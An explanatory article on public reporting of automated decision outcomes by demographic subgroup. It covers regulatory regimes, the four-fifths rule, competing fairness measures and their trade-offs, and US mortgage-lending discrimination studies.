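# Public reporting of AI decision outcomes by subgroup

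## What is reported, and why publication might work as oversight

Public reporting of AI decision outcomes by subgroup means publishing how an organisation's automated decisions turn out for different groups, such as the share of loan applications a bank approves by race or the share of posts a platform wrongly removes by language. Some organisations publish these figures because a law or court settlement requires it, and others do so voluntarily. The practice is older than AI. US mortgage lenders have reported under a federal statute since the 1970s, and hospitals, schools and police forces report under other laws. Software now makes or heavily shapes many of the decisions in those records, and lawmakers have begun to write reporting requirements that cover the software itself.

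### Outcomes, subgroup figures and the duty to publish

A decision outcome is the result of a decision process for a person, such as an approved loan, a rejected job application, a flagged benefit claim or a removed post. It differs from a model's score on a test because it also depends on who applied, where the organisation set the cut-off, and whether its staff followed the model's advice.

A subgroup figure is an outcome figure broken down by a characteristic such as race, sex, age, disability or language. The simplest ones only count what happened. Error rates also require knowing what the right decision would have been. A lender learns that it approved the wrong person when the borrower defaults, but it rarely learns that it rejected the wrong person, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.

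A public reporting duty is an obligation to publish subgroup figures about real decisions at regular intervals, where anyone can read them. Several better-known instruments of AI regulation lack at least one of these features.

Impact assessments are meant to identify a system's risks in advance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one before high-risk processing of personal data, and Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire, which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put at 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The EU AI Act adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems, but an amending regulation has postponed the Act's duties for its listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid. Model documentation, such as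 a model card, records how a developer built and tested a model, and pre-deployment tests check the system before it is used on the public. Cen and Alur call such checks prospective and contrast them with retrospective audits, which examine what a system has already done. Subgroup outcome figures are retrospective, and they can reveal problems that arise only in use. Roughly for this reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that regulators judge high-risk systems by meaningful outcomes where they operate, and not by predefined audit procedures alone.

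Some disclosures concern real decisions but reach too few people to allow public oversight. US credit law entitles rejected applicants to the reasons for their rejection, but each letter goes to one person, so the public cannot see a rejection rate. Other figures go only to a regulator. US employers with 100 or more staff file an annual report, the EEO-1, on the sex and race of their workforce by job category. It covers the people who work there, not the applicants the employer turned down, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) voted in July to propose abolishing it. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is public, but it covers systems rather than outcomes. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) says the standard asks public bodies about a system's ownership, rationale, data and risks, which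 describe the system but do not count its decisions.

### A lender, two groups and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and approves 600. It receives 400 from group B and approves 180. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, is 600/1,000 = 0.60 for A and 180/400 = 0.45 for B. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

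0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the statistical finding that a procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The guidelines govern hiring and promotion, not credit, so the lender example only illustrates the arithmetic. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold, and it would have needed to approve 192 group B applicants, twelve more than it did, to reach 0.80.

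The rule has exceptions in both directions. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than a fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. When numbers are small, a single decision can change the result. If the lender had only 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B, and approved 30 and 9 of them, the impact ratio would still be 0.75. One more approval in group B would raise it to 0.83, and the lender would pass.

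The ratio also depends on which outcome it compares. A lender that approves 95% of group A and 80% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold, but it rejects group B four times as often as group A.

The figures also depend on where in the process outcomes are counted. The guidelines start with the result of the whole selection process for a job, which they call the "bottom line". If that shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually ask the employer to examine the separate steps. An automated screen that rejects far too many women could therefore escape attention if later interviews favoured women. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse impact law may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

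The rule's official standing is now uncertain. It supports the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC planned to remove the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. After rescission, anyone could still compute an impact ratio, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the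 statute behind the guidelines, on disparate-impact grounds.

### The main regimes

The reporting regimes differ most in what outsiders can recompute. Readers can choose their own comparisons if a regime publishes application-level data, with one row per application, but a summary table limits them to comparisons chosen in advance.

| Regime | Who reports | Which outcome | Which groups | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
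| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (US, 1975) | Mortgage lenders | Applications approved, denied or withdrawn; loan terms | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | Application-level data and summary tables |
| Local Law 144 (New York City, 2021) | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Candidates whom the tool selects or scores highly | Sex, race and ethnicity | Summary table from an independent auditor |
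| School report cards (US federal law) | States and school districts | Test results, graduation | Race, family income, disability, English learners | Summary table |
| Hospital report cards (New York State heart surgery and others) | Hospitals, through the state | Deaths after treatment | Usually none: figures are by hospital or surgeon | Summary table |
| Racial and Identity Profiling Act (California, 2015) | Police agencies | Stops, searches, arrests | Perceived race, gender, age, disability | One row per person stopped, and an annual report |
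| Prior-authorisation rule (US, 2024) | Health insurers in federal programmes | Requests for treatment approved, denied, or approved on appeal | None | Summary table |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Content removals; accuracy of automated moderation | Official EU language, for accuracy on the largest platforms | Summary tables, and a database of single decisions without group labels |
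| System cards and similar reports (largely voluntary) | AI labs | Mostly test results, seldom real decisions | Varies by lab | Narrative with tables |

New York City's hiring law and the labs' reports exist because of AI. The Digital Services Act covers both human and automated moderation, but requires accuracy figures only for automated tools. The other regimes cover AI only where organisations have automated decisions that the law already required them to record. Mortgage lending is the clearest case. As Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model*, US lenders have used algorithms for most of the half-century in which the law has forbidden them to discriminate. Figures from these older regimes describe the whole decision process, including the work of loan officers, and seldom isolate the model's contribution. The hospital and school rows mostly record human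 work. They are included because researchers have spent decades studying how hospitals and schools respond to publication, and there is no comparable evidence for reporting rules written for AI.

### The case for publication, in five premises

The fullest recent argument for publishing these figures, rather than having a regulator collect them in private, treats the organisation as an agent and the public as its principal. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that whoever designs or runs a decision system does not bear the full consequences of its mistakes, which fall on rejected applicants and on society. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those mistakes were avoidable. The organisation thus has a reason to underinvest in good decisions and a further reason not to disclose that it has done so. The problem remains under automation, which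 shifts discretion to the people who choose the training data and the objective. Cofone and Strandburg would require two kinds of figure wherever society has a significant interest in the decisions: the distribution of outcomes across groups, and an "error profile" showing the rates of undeserved approvals and undeserved rejections for the population and its significant subgroups.

Cofone and Strandburg respond to the objection that many organisations do not know their error rates. They argue that an organisation unable to estimate them for a consequential system has already failed a minimum standard, and that outcomes by group can be counted even when nobody knows the right answers. Similarly, the Uniform Guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep records of impact if it employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest.

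For publication to improve decisions in this way, five things have to be true:

1. Unfair decisions leave a trace in recorded outcomes.
2. The published figures preserve the trace.
3. Organisations can publish the figures without exposing individuals.
4. Organisations respond by improving their decisions, and not merely their figures.
5. Someone able to act reads the figures and acts.

The premise about traces is false when the unfairness happens before the record begins or lies in something the record does not measure. *AllotNet* gives an example of unfairness that comes before the record. In Togo 53% of women own a phone, against 79% of men, so a scheme that picks aid recipients from phone data has passed over more women than men before any model runs. Those women would not appear in a table of approvals and rejections. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a case where the record missed what mattered,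 an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future cost. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so at the same risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Anyone who checked the predictions against actual spending would have found little wrong with them, but a measure closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

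The second premise fails when totals, pooling or suppression hide an existing trace from readers of the published figures. If the lender in the example published only its overall approval rate, readers would see 780 approvals out of 1,400, or 56%, but not the gap between groups. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point with error rates. A system that is wrong 10% of the time overall may be wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another. This is possible if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the people assessed, which is about the size of many minorities.

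More detailed figures preserve more evidence of unfairness, but they also make it easier to identify people. If every table detailed enough to show the unfairness also identifies someone, the figures can't be published without exposing people. If the lender had four group B applicants in one small town and denied them all, every neighbour could learn what happened to each of the four from a table by town and group. US mortgage data shows one compromise. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026) released individual loan records for 2025 from 4,782 institutions. These records were modified to protect consumers' privacy, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*.

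The fourth premise is false if the organisation finds it easier to change the reported figure than to change its decisions. Our lender could quietly talk 40 of its weakest group B applicants out of applying. It would then approve 180 of 360, a selection rate of 0.50, and its impact ratio would rise to 0.83 even though it had approved nobody new. Cofone and Strandburg maintain that outcome and error figures raise no legitimate worry about gaming, but they mean gaming by applicants, who learn too little from such figures to trick the system. Their argument is persuasive, but it does not cover the lender's own incentives.

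The last premise fails if the only people who read the figures have no power over the organisation, or if those with power do not read them. Mortgage reporting is at least meant for readers who can act on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation that implements it lists among its purposes "identifying possible discriminatory lending patterns" and enforcing anti-discrimination laws. Those laws are separate from the reporting statute, which does not itself forbid discrimination. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in and around US lending and found that the key driver of compliance work was supervision, in which examiners routinely inspect lenders whether or not anyone has complained. Most supervision happens out of public view, so the finding is evidence against relying on publication alone, though it leaves open how much published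 data helps examiners and plaintiffs decide where to look.

In Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, publication is the first step of an inquiry. A strong disparity in the published figures creates a presumption that the organisation can rebut. The organisation must explain the pattern, and if the explanation fails, a court or regulator can order it to disclose more about the system. A good deal therefore depends on how reliably a gap between groups points to an unfair decision.

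## What a gap between groups does and does not show

The lender in the example approved 60% of group A's applicants and 45% of group B's. It may have held group B to a higher standard, or it may have held everyone to the same standard and received a smaller share of strong applications from group B. The published totals would be the same either way, so a reader needs another measure, and usually more data, to tell which happened.

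### Five measures and the data they need

The variable D is 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if it does not. Y is 1 if the applicant repays, or would have repaid if approved, and 0 otherwise. G is the applicant's group. The share of group A's applicants whom the lender approves is P(D = 1 | G = A).

The raw gap is the difference between the selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B) = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

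The impact ratio divides the same two numbers. Statisticians call either comparison a benchmark test.

The gap after controls compares applicants who are alike in other recorded respects, such as income and credit history. With X standing for those facts, it is the average over X of

P(D = 1 | G = A, X) − P(D = 1 | G = B, X)

Analysts usually estimate it with a regression.

Error rates compare the lender's decisions with whether applicants would repay. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of would-be defaulters in group G whom the lender approves. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G), is the share of would-be repayers in the group whom it rejects.

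A model is calibrated by group when P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) is the same for both groups at every score s, where S is the score used to make the decision. If a lending model is calibrated this way, applicants who score 700 repay equally often in both groups.

The economist Gary Becker's outcome test compares how approved people in each group later fare, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) versus P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). If group B's borrowers repay more often, the lender presumably demanded more of them before lending.

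| Measure | Data it needs | Does a published table usually support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Applicants and approvals, by group | Yes |
| Gap after controls | One row per applicant, with the facts the decision-maker saw | No; application-level data supports it in part |
| Gaps in error rates | The right answer for everyone, including the rejected | Rarely |
| Calibration by group | Each person's score and later outcome | Rarely |
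| Outcome test | Later outcomes of approved people, by group | Sometimes, as when police record what their searches found |

### The dispute over controls

Suppose the lender sorts applicants by credit history. In group A, 800 of the 1,000 applicants have a strong history, and in group B 200 of the 400 do. In both groups, the lender approves 70% of applicants with a strong history and 20% of those with a weak one. That gives 560 + 40 = 600 approvals in group A and 140 + 40 = 180 in group B, which match the totals in the published table. The raw gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points, but it falls to zero after controlling for credit history.

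The raw gap made an even-handed lender look unfair because it left out a legitimate factor that differed between the groups, a problem called omitted-variable bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider it the norm, since nobody can record everything a decision-maker takes into account. A total that pools several jobs or loan products can mislead in the same way.

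But the adjusted figure clears the lender only if credit history is a good reason to turn someone down. Suppose a "strong history" meant ten years as a customer of this bank and had little to do with repayment. The adjusted gap would still be zero, because the analyst would have controlled for the rule that shut group B out. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Ayres illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case behind the disparate-impact doctrine. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap without making the requirement any more defensible. Similarly, an analyst who controlled for neighbourhood when studying redlining, the refusal of mortgages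 in minority neighbourhoods, would have found no discrimination.

Many variables fall between these cases. A postcode may help predict risk, but where neighbourhoods are segregated it also closely tracks race. Even the ability to repay can result from earlier discrimination. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints an essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a disabled person who cannot repay a loan because employers refuse to hire them. A lender that treats equally creditworthy people equally will pass that disadvantage on. Whether the lender should be held responsible for it is a legal and moral question that the choice of control variables cannot settle.

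Jung and colleagues propose a method for decisions with a clear purpose. They use every available fact to estimate each person's risk, then control for that risk alone, so that a fact counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. They tried this on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is armed, so finding a weapon is a reasonable measure of success. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

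Before any adjustment, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had. Controlling for every recorded fact lowered this ratio to about 1.2, while controlling only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2. The full set of controls included items such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races than for others but which hardly predicted weapons. The model estimated that 2.7% of the white people stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of the Black people, so comparing people at equal risk widened the gap.

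The result held up when the analysis allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, so it is fairly convincing for frisks. The method is harder to apply to decisions such as hiring, because employers disagree about what counts as success and often do not record it. A related problem arises when hospital report cards adjust death rates for how ill the patients were.

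### How a fair lender can fail the outcome test

Becker's test, which looks only at whether approved borrowers repaid, can give the wrong answer even when the lender is even-handed. Its appeal is that it seems to avoid the argument about controls.

Say the lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.80, in both groups. Of the people it approves in group A, 80% have a probability of 0.95 and 20% have a probability of 0.85. In group B the shares are reversed. The average repayment rates are:

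Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93

Group B: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.87

Default rates are 7% among group A's borrowers and 13% among group B's. By Becker's reasoning, the lender has been lenient to group B, although it applied the same cut-off to everybody. The test uses the average approved borrower, but the lender's standard shows only in the weakest borrower it would accept. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because most approved borrowers are well inside the margin and their strength affects the average.

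The same distortion can conceal discrimination. If the lender began rejecting half of group B's applicants at 0.85 and none of group A's, group B's default rate would fall only to 11.7%, still well above 7%. The outcome test would therefore still suggest that the lender was being lenient towards group B.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes what looks like a real case of a misleading outcome test, in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. Since searches of Black drivers succeeded more often, the outcome test suggests that police discriminated against white drivers. But the paper estimates that officers searched Black drivers when they suspected at least a 6% chance of contraband,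 and white drivers only when they suspected at least a 9% chance, which is evidence of discrimination against Black drivers. Searches of Black drivers may have succeeded more often because officers more often saw contraband in plain view during those stops. The estimates depend on assumptions about how suspicion varies among drivers, which cannot be fully checked against the data.

A simpler remedy is to read the raw gap and the outcome test together. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that if a lender approves a group less often and that group's borrowers repay more often, the lender is holding the group to a higher standard. The proof requires one condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property, which here means that as the estimated chance of repayment rises, the group's share of applicants at each level only rises or only falls.

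Under that condition, one group is stronger throughout. If both groups face the same cut-off, the stronger group has both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore be facing a stricter cut-off than the other group. In the lending example, group B has fewer approvals and more defaults, so the combined test is inconclusive. A lender with a single cut-off should get that result, but a lender that discriminated mildly could get it too.

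Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022, using data that the state's racial profiling law requires. If officers search one group more often than another and find contraband less often, they are searching that group on weaker evidence. By this standard, 33 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people, and nearly all the remaining results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people.

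The test can give the wrong answer when the monotone condition fails. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed two hypothetical situations with identical published figures. In both, police search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and 39% and 44% of those searches succeed. Police set a lower bar for searching the first group in one situation and a higher bar in the other. In thelat­ter, officers can more easily tell guilty from innocent in the group they search less, which breaks the monotone condition. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in data on online loans, law-school applicants, bail and police stops, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. It is inconclusive more often as the groups' underlying rates diverge, and it does not measure how severe the discrimination is.

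The test is well suited to public reporting because it needs only totals by group. A regulator could add each group's repayment rate to a table of approvals, and readers could apply the test without seeing any applicant's record.

### The missing outcomes of rejected people

The lack of repayment records for rejected applicants is an example of what researchers call selective labels, where the decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer sees how candidates perform only if it hires them.

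The lender's error rates are very uncertain because its records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In group B, the lender approved 180 people, of whom about 157 repaid, and rejected 220. If none of the 220 would have repaid, the false negative rate is zero. If all of them would have, it is 220 / (220 + 157), or 58%. For group A, with 558 repaid loans and 400 rejections, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 42%. A reader can't tell from these records alone which group had the higher rate of wrongful rejections.

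Analysts usually estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected people would have behaved like approved people with the same recorded characteristics. Jung and colleagues explain why this assumption may fail. Police officers decide whom to frisk partly based on things they never record, such as suspicious answers to questions. The people they frisk are therefore more likely to be armed than people with similar records whom they let go, so a model trained on frisks will overestimate the risk for people who weren't frisked. A lender could get better estimates by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to absorb the extra defaults.

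### Why one headline figure cannot settle the matter

For some decisions, the right answer can be observed for everyone. The best-known dispute about error rates began with such a dataset, from Broward County, Florida. It recorded criminal defendants' scores from a risk tool called COMPAS and whether each defendant, whatever their score, reoffended within two years. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally accurate for both races because the same share of those who received it went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

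Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the findings on both sides were correct and that one followed from the other. Let a "positive" now be a high-risk label, p the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. These quantities always satisfy

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

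If a tool's positive predictive value (the share of people it labels high-risk who reoffend) is equal across groups but the groups' reoffending rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that 60% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend in both groups, and that the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both. The false positive rate would then be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, even if nobody had acted with malice or made a mistake.

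Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted a score that was calibrated in each group and that also gave the same average to both groups' reoffenders, and the same average to both groups' non-reoffenders. This is possible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The core of the proof takes a few lines. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p. If non-reoffenders average x and reoffenders average y, then

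(1 − p)x + py = p

Perfect prediction, with x = 0 and y = 1, satisfies this equation for any p. Otherwise the equation rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect. An organisation can balance its error rates if it gives up calibration, but then the same score means different things for different groups.

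When base rates differ, equal selection rates also conflict with calibration, at least if decisions are based on the scores in the usual way. Legislators who require one headline figure are therefore choosing which inequalities in the other measures to tolerate. If organisations can choose their own figure, each has an incentive to publish whichever looks best. That figure may still be a defensible one, as were those used by both sides of the COMPAS dispute.

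The choice of which measure to publish should probably depend on the harm an error causes. Chouldechova considers a simple policy where a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and any other label the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial difference in average penalty then equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With the illustrative rates above, and a label that adds twelve months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two months more on average than white non-reoffenders. This is a strong reason to publish false positive rates where a label leads to punishment. Where a score allocates extra help, reports should give more attention to the people it misses.

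The theorems don't justify every gap, either. Chouldechova's formula shows how large a difference in one error rate the base rates require, given the other figures, and an organisation with a larger gap still has to explain the excess. The base rates may also be misleading, because reoffending in such data usually means a new arrest, and arrests partly reflect how closely the police watch a group.

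### When the model predicts the wrong thing

All the measures that use Y depend on Y being the right thing to measure. In the health-care case from the first section, it was not. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme of extra care. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

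The algorithm was fair when judged by cost, which it was predicting, but badly skewed when judged by illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The skew arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

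An ordinary outcome table would have misled readers about which group was disadvantaged. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled. That works out to about 2.1% of Black patients and 1.2% of white patients enrolled in a given year, which gives white patients an impact ratio of 0.57. Anyone applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the programme disadvantaged white people.

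A table of chronic illnesses among selected patients, by race, might have revealed the problem. But someone would first have had to doubt that cost was the right target, and then link scores with clinical records. Obermeyer and colleagues did both, then trained three new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a target that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

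Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that audits should name the proxies a system uses and explain why they represent the social goal. This would be useful in any published table, because readers would at least learn that "high risk" meant "expensive". Later work has looked for automatic warnings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method, AEquity, that identified the less biased target in this kind of data using only 1,024 patients' records. However, it still needs individual records and several candidate targets to compare.

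### Raw gaps as a guide to where to look

The best argument for publishing raw gaps is that readers can treat them as reasons to investigate rather than as verdicts. Counts of applications and approvals are easy to produce and leave the organisation little room to choose flattering controls. An examiner who can inspect only a few lenders out of thousands can use them to decide where to start. In the New York frisk figures, a difference between 44% and 57% proved nothing by itself, but it was a good reason to examine the records, which showed a larger disparity at equal risk. Had the police published only the figure with every control included, the problem would have looked minor. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal uses raw gaps in this way, requiring an organisation to explain a strong disparity.

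Some inspectors who use raw gaps as a guide, though, will look in the wrong place. Suppose the lender advertises in neighbourhoods it used to ignore and attracts 100 more group B applicants, of whom it approves 30. Thirty more people have loans, but group B's selection rate drops from 0.45 to 210/500 = 0.42, and the impact ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.70. A competitor that discourages the same people from applying will look better. The Uniform Guidelines allow for special recruiting drives, but a reader who ranks lenders by their gaps can make that allowance only if they know a drive took place.

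Anyone who uses gaps to decide where to look also has no reason to look where the gap is small or runs in the unexpected direction. Publishing later outcomes next to selection rates would narrow the search, because a lender that approves group B less often is a much better candidate for inspection if its group B borrowers also default less often. This would not have helped with the health-care algorithm if the hospital had reported costs as the later outcome, because patients of both races with the same score had almost the same costs.

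## Mortgage applications in the United States

For more than thirty years, researchers have argued about whether US mortgage lenders treat minority applicants worse than white applicants. The answer has changed each time someone added more information, so mortgage lending is a good test of how far published data can resolve such disputes.

### How the file grew

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 required lenders to disclose their loans by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Residents could see whether a bank had stopped lending in their neighbourhood, but not whom it turned away. In 1989 Congress extended the disclosures to applications and denials, along with the race, sex and income of applicants. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for lending in poorer areas, says Congress did so because there was evidence of widespread discrimination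 and tract totals were too coarse to detect it (NCRC, 2026).

Even then, the file contained little information about whether an applicant was a good risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required lenders to collect more data, including credit scores, ages and interest rates, and the CFPB issued the detailed rule in October 2015. Since 2018, most lenders have had to report each applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and combined loan-to-value ratio (the total borrowing secured by the home as a share of its value).

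Under the 2015 rule, lenders must also report any automated underwriting system they used and what it recommended. These systems assess whether a loan application meets a programme's standards. Lenders must now also report a reason for every denial, which was previously optional. A 2018 law exempts many small lenders from reporting the newer fields.

NCRC counts 56 public fields in the mortgage application data. The CFPB withholds several others or publishes them in less precise form to protect applicants' privacy.

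| Part of the record | In the public row | In the confidential file only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Race, ethnicity, sex, income, age band | Exact age, credit score |
| Property | Census tract, rounded value | Street address, exact value |
| Loan | Rounded amount, interest rate, fees, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio (mostly in bands) | Exact amount, exact debt-to-income ratio |
| Decision | Approved, denied or withdrawn; reasons for denial; name of the underwriting system | The system's recommendation, exact dates |

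A reader can therefore learn that a lender ran an application through a particular piece of software and then denied it, but not whether the software recommended approval.

For 2025, the CFPB posted a file for each of the nearly 4,800 lenders that reported, and one file that combines them all. Before the 2015 rule, people had to ask a lender for its file. The number of records rises and falls with interest rates. The 2018 and 2019 files together held nearly 15 million decided applications for first mortgages to buy or refinance a single-family home that the applicant would live in.

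### The Boston study

Lenders first reported applicants' race in their 1990 data. In the Boston area, they rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants that year. Lenders replied that the figures left out credit history and most of the other facts they used to make their decisions.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston responded by asking the area's lenders for those facts. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) added information from credit reports and lenders' worksheets to about 3,000 applications. Accounting for this information reduced the denial gap from 18 percentage points to a little over 8. The lenders were right that the raw figure exaggerated the difference in treatment, but more than two-fifths of the gap remained.

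Critics found errors in the data and proposed additional variables that might explain the rest of the gap. The gap disappeared in some re-analyses that corrected the errors, but not in most. Other critics, including Gary Becker, argued that researchers should instead compare defaults, using Becker's outcome test.

Besides the problem of infra-marginality, that test has a difficulty specific to mortgages. A default is a poor measure of what a loan earned the lender, because the government guarantees much of the credit risk and borrowers of different races repay early at different rates.

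### A public analysis without credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigated technology, repeated the exercise with public data. It analysed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance. By then the public data included debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and The Markup controlled for both, as well as income and other factors. It reported that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

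The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that The Markup's analysis did not include credit scores. The objection was sound, but the public file did not contain them, so neither The Markup nor the associations could use it to find out how much of the gap the scores explained.

### What the confidential file added

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three Federal Reserve economists, had access to the withheld fields. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), they concluded that differences in applicants' recorded risk explain most of the racial gap in denials. The 2024 working paper of the same title shows how the gap shrinks as they add information. The following figures come from more than nine million applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans in 2018 and 2019.

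| Facts held constant | Black–white denial gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Those in the file before 2018, such as income, loan amount and county | 8.4 |
| The same, plus credit score | 5.0 |
| The same, plus debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 |
| The same, plus which lender decided | 2.7 |

The older fields explained little of the gap. Readers of today's public file can explain more of it because the file includes the two ratios, but they still cannot compare applicants with the same credit score. Black applicants' scores averaged about 40 points lower than white applicants'. The lenders' associations were therefore right that credit scores mattered a great deal. The Markup's percentages are not directly comparable with these gaps because they describe relative likelihoods for a different set of loans.

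The main analysis covers the 8,975,213 applications handled by the underwriting systems of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the FHA insures loans to borrowers with small down payments or weaker credit. Among these applications, lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. The four-fifths rule would not have flagged this difference, because approval rates of 82% and 92% give an impact ratio of 0.89.

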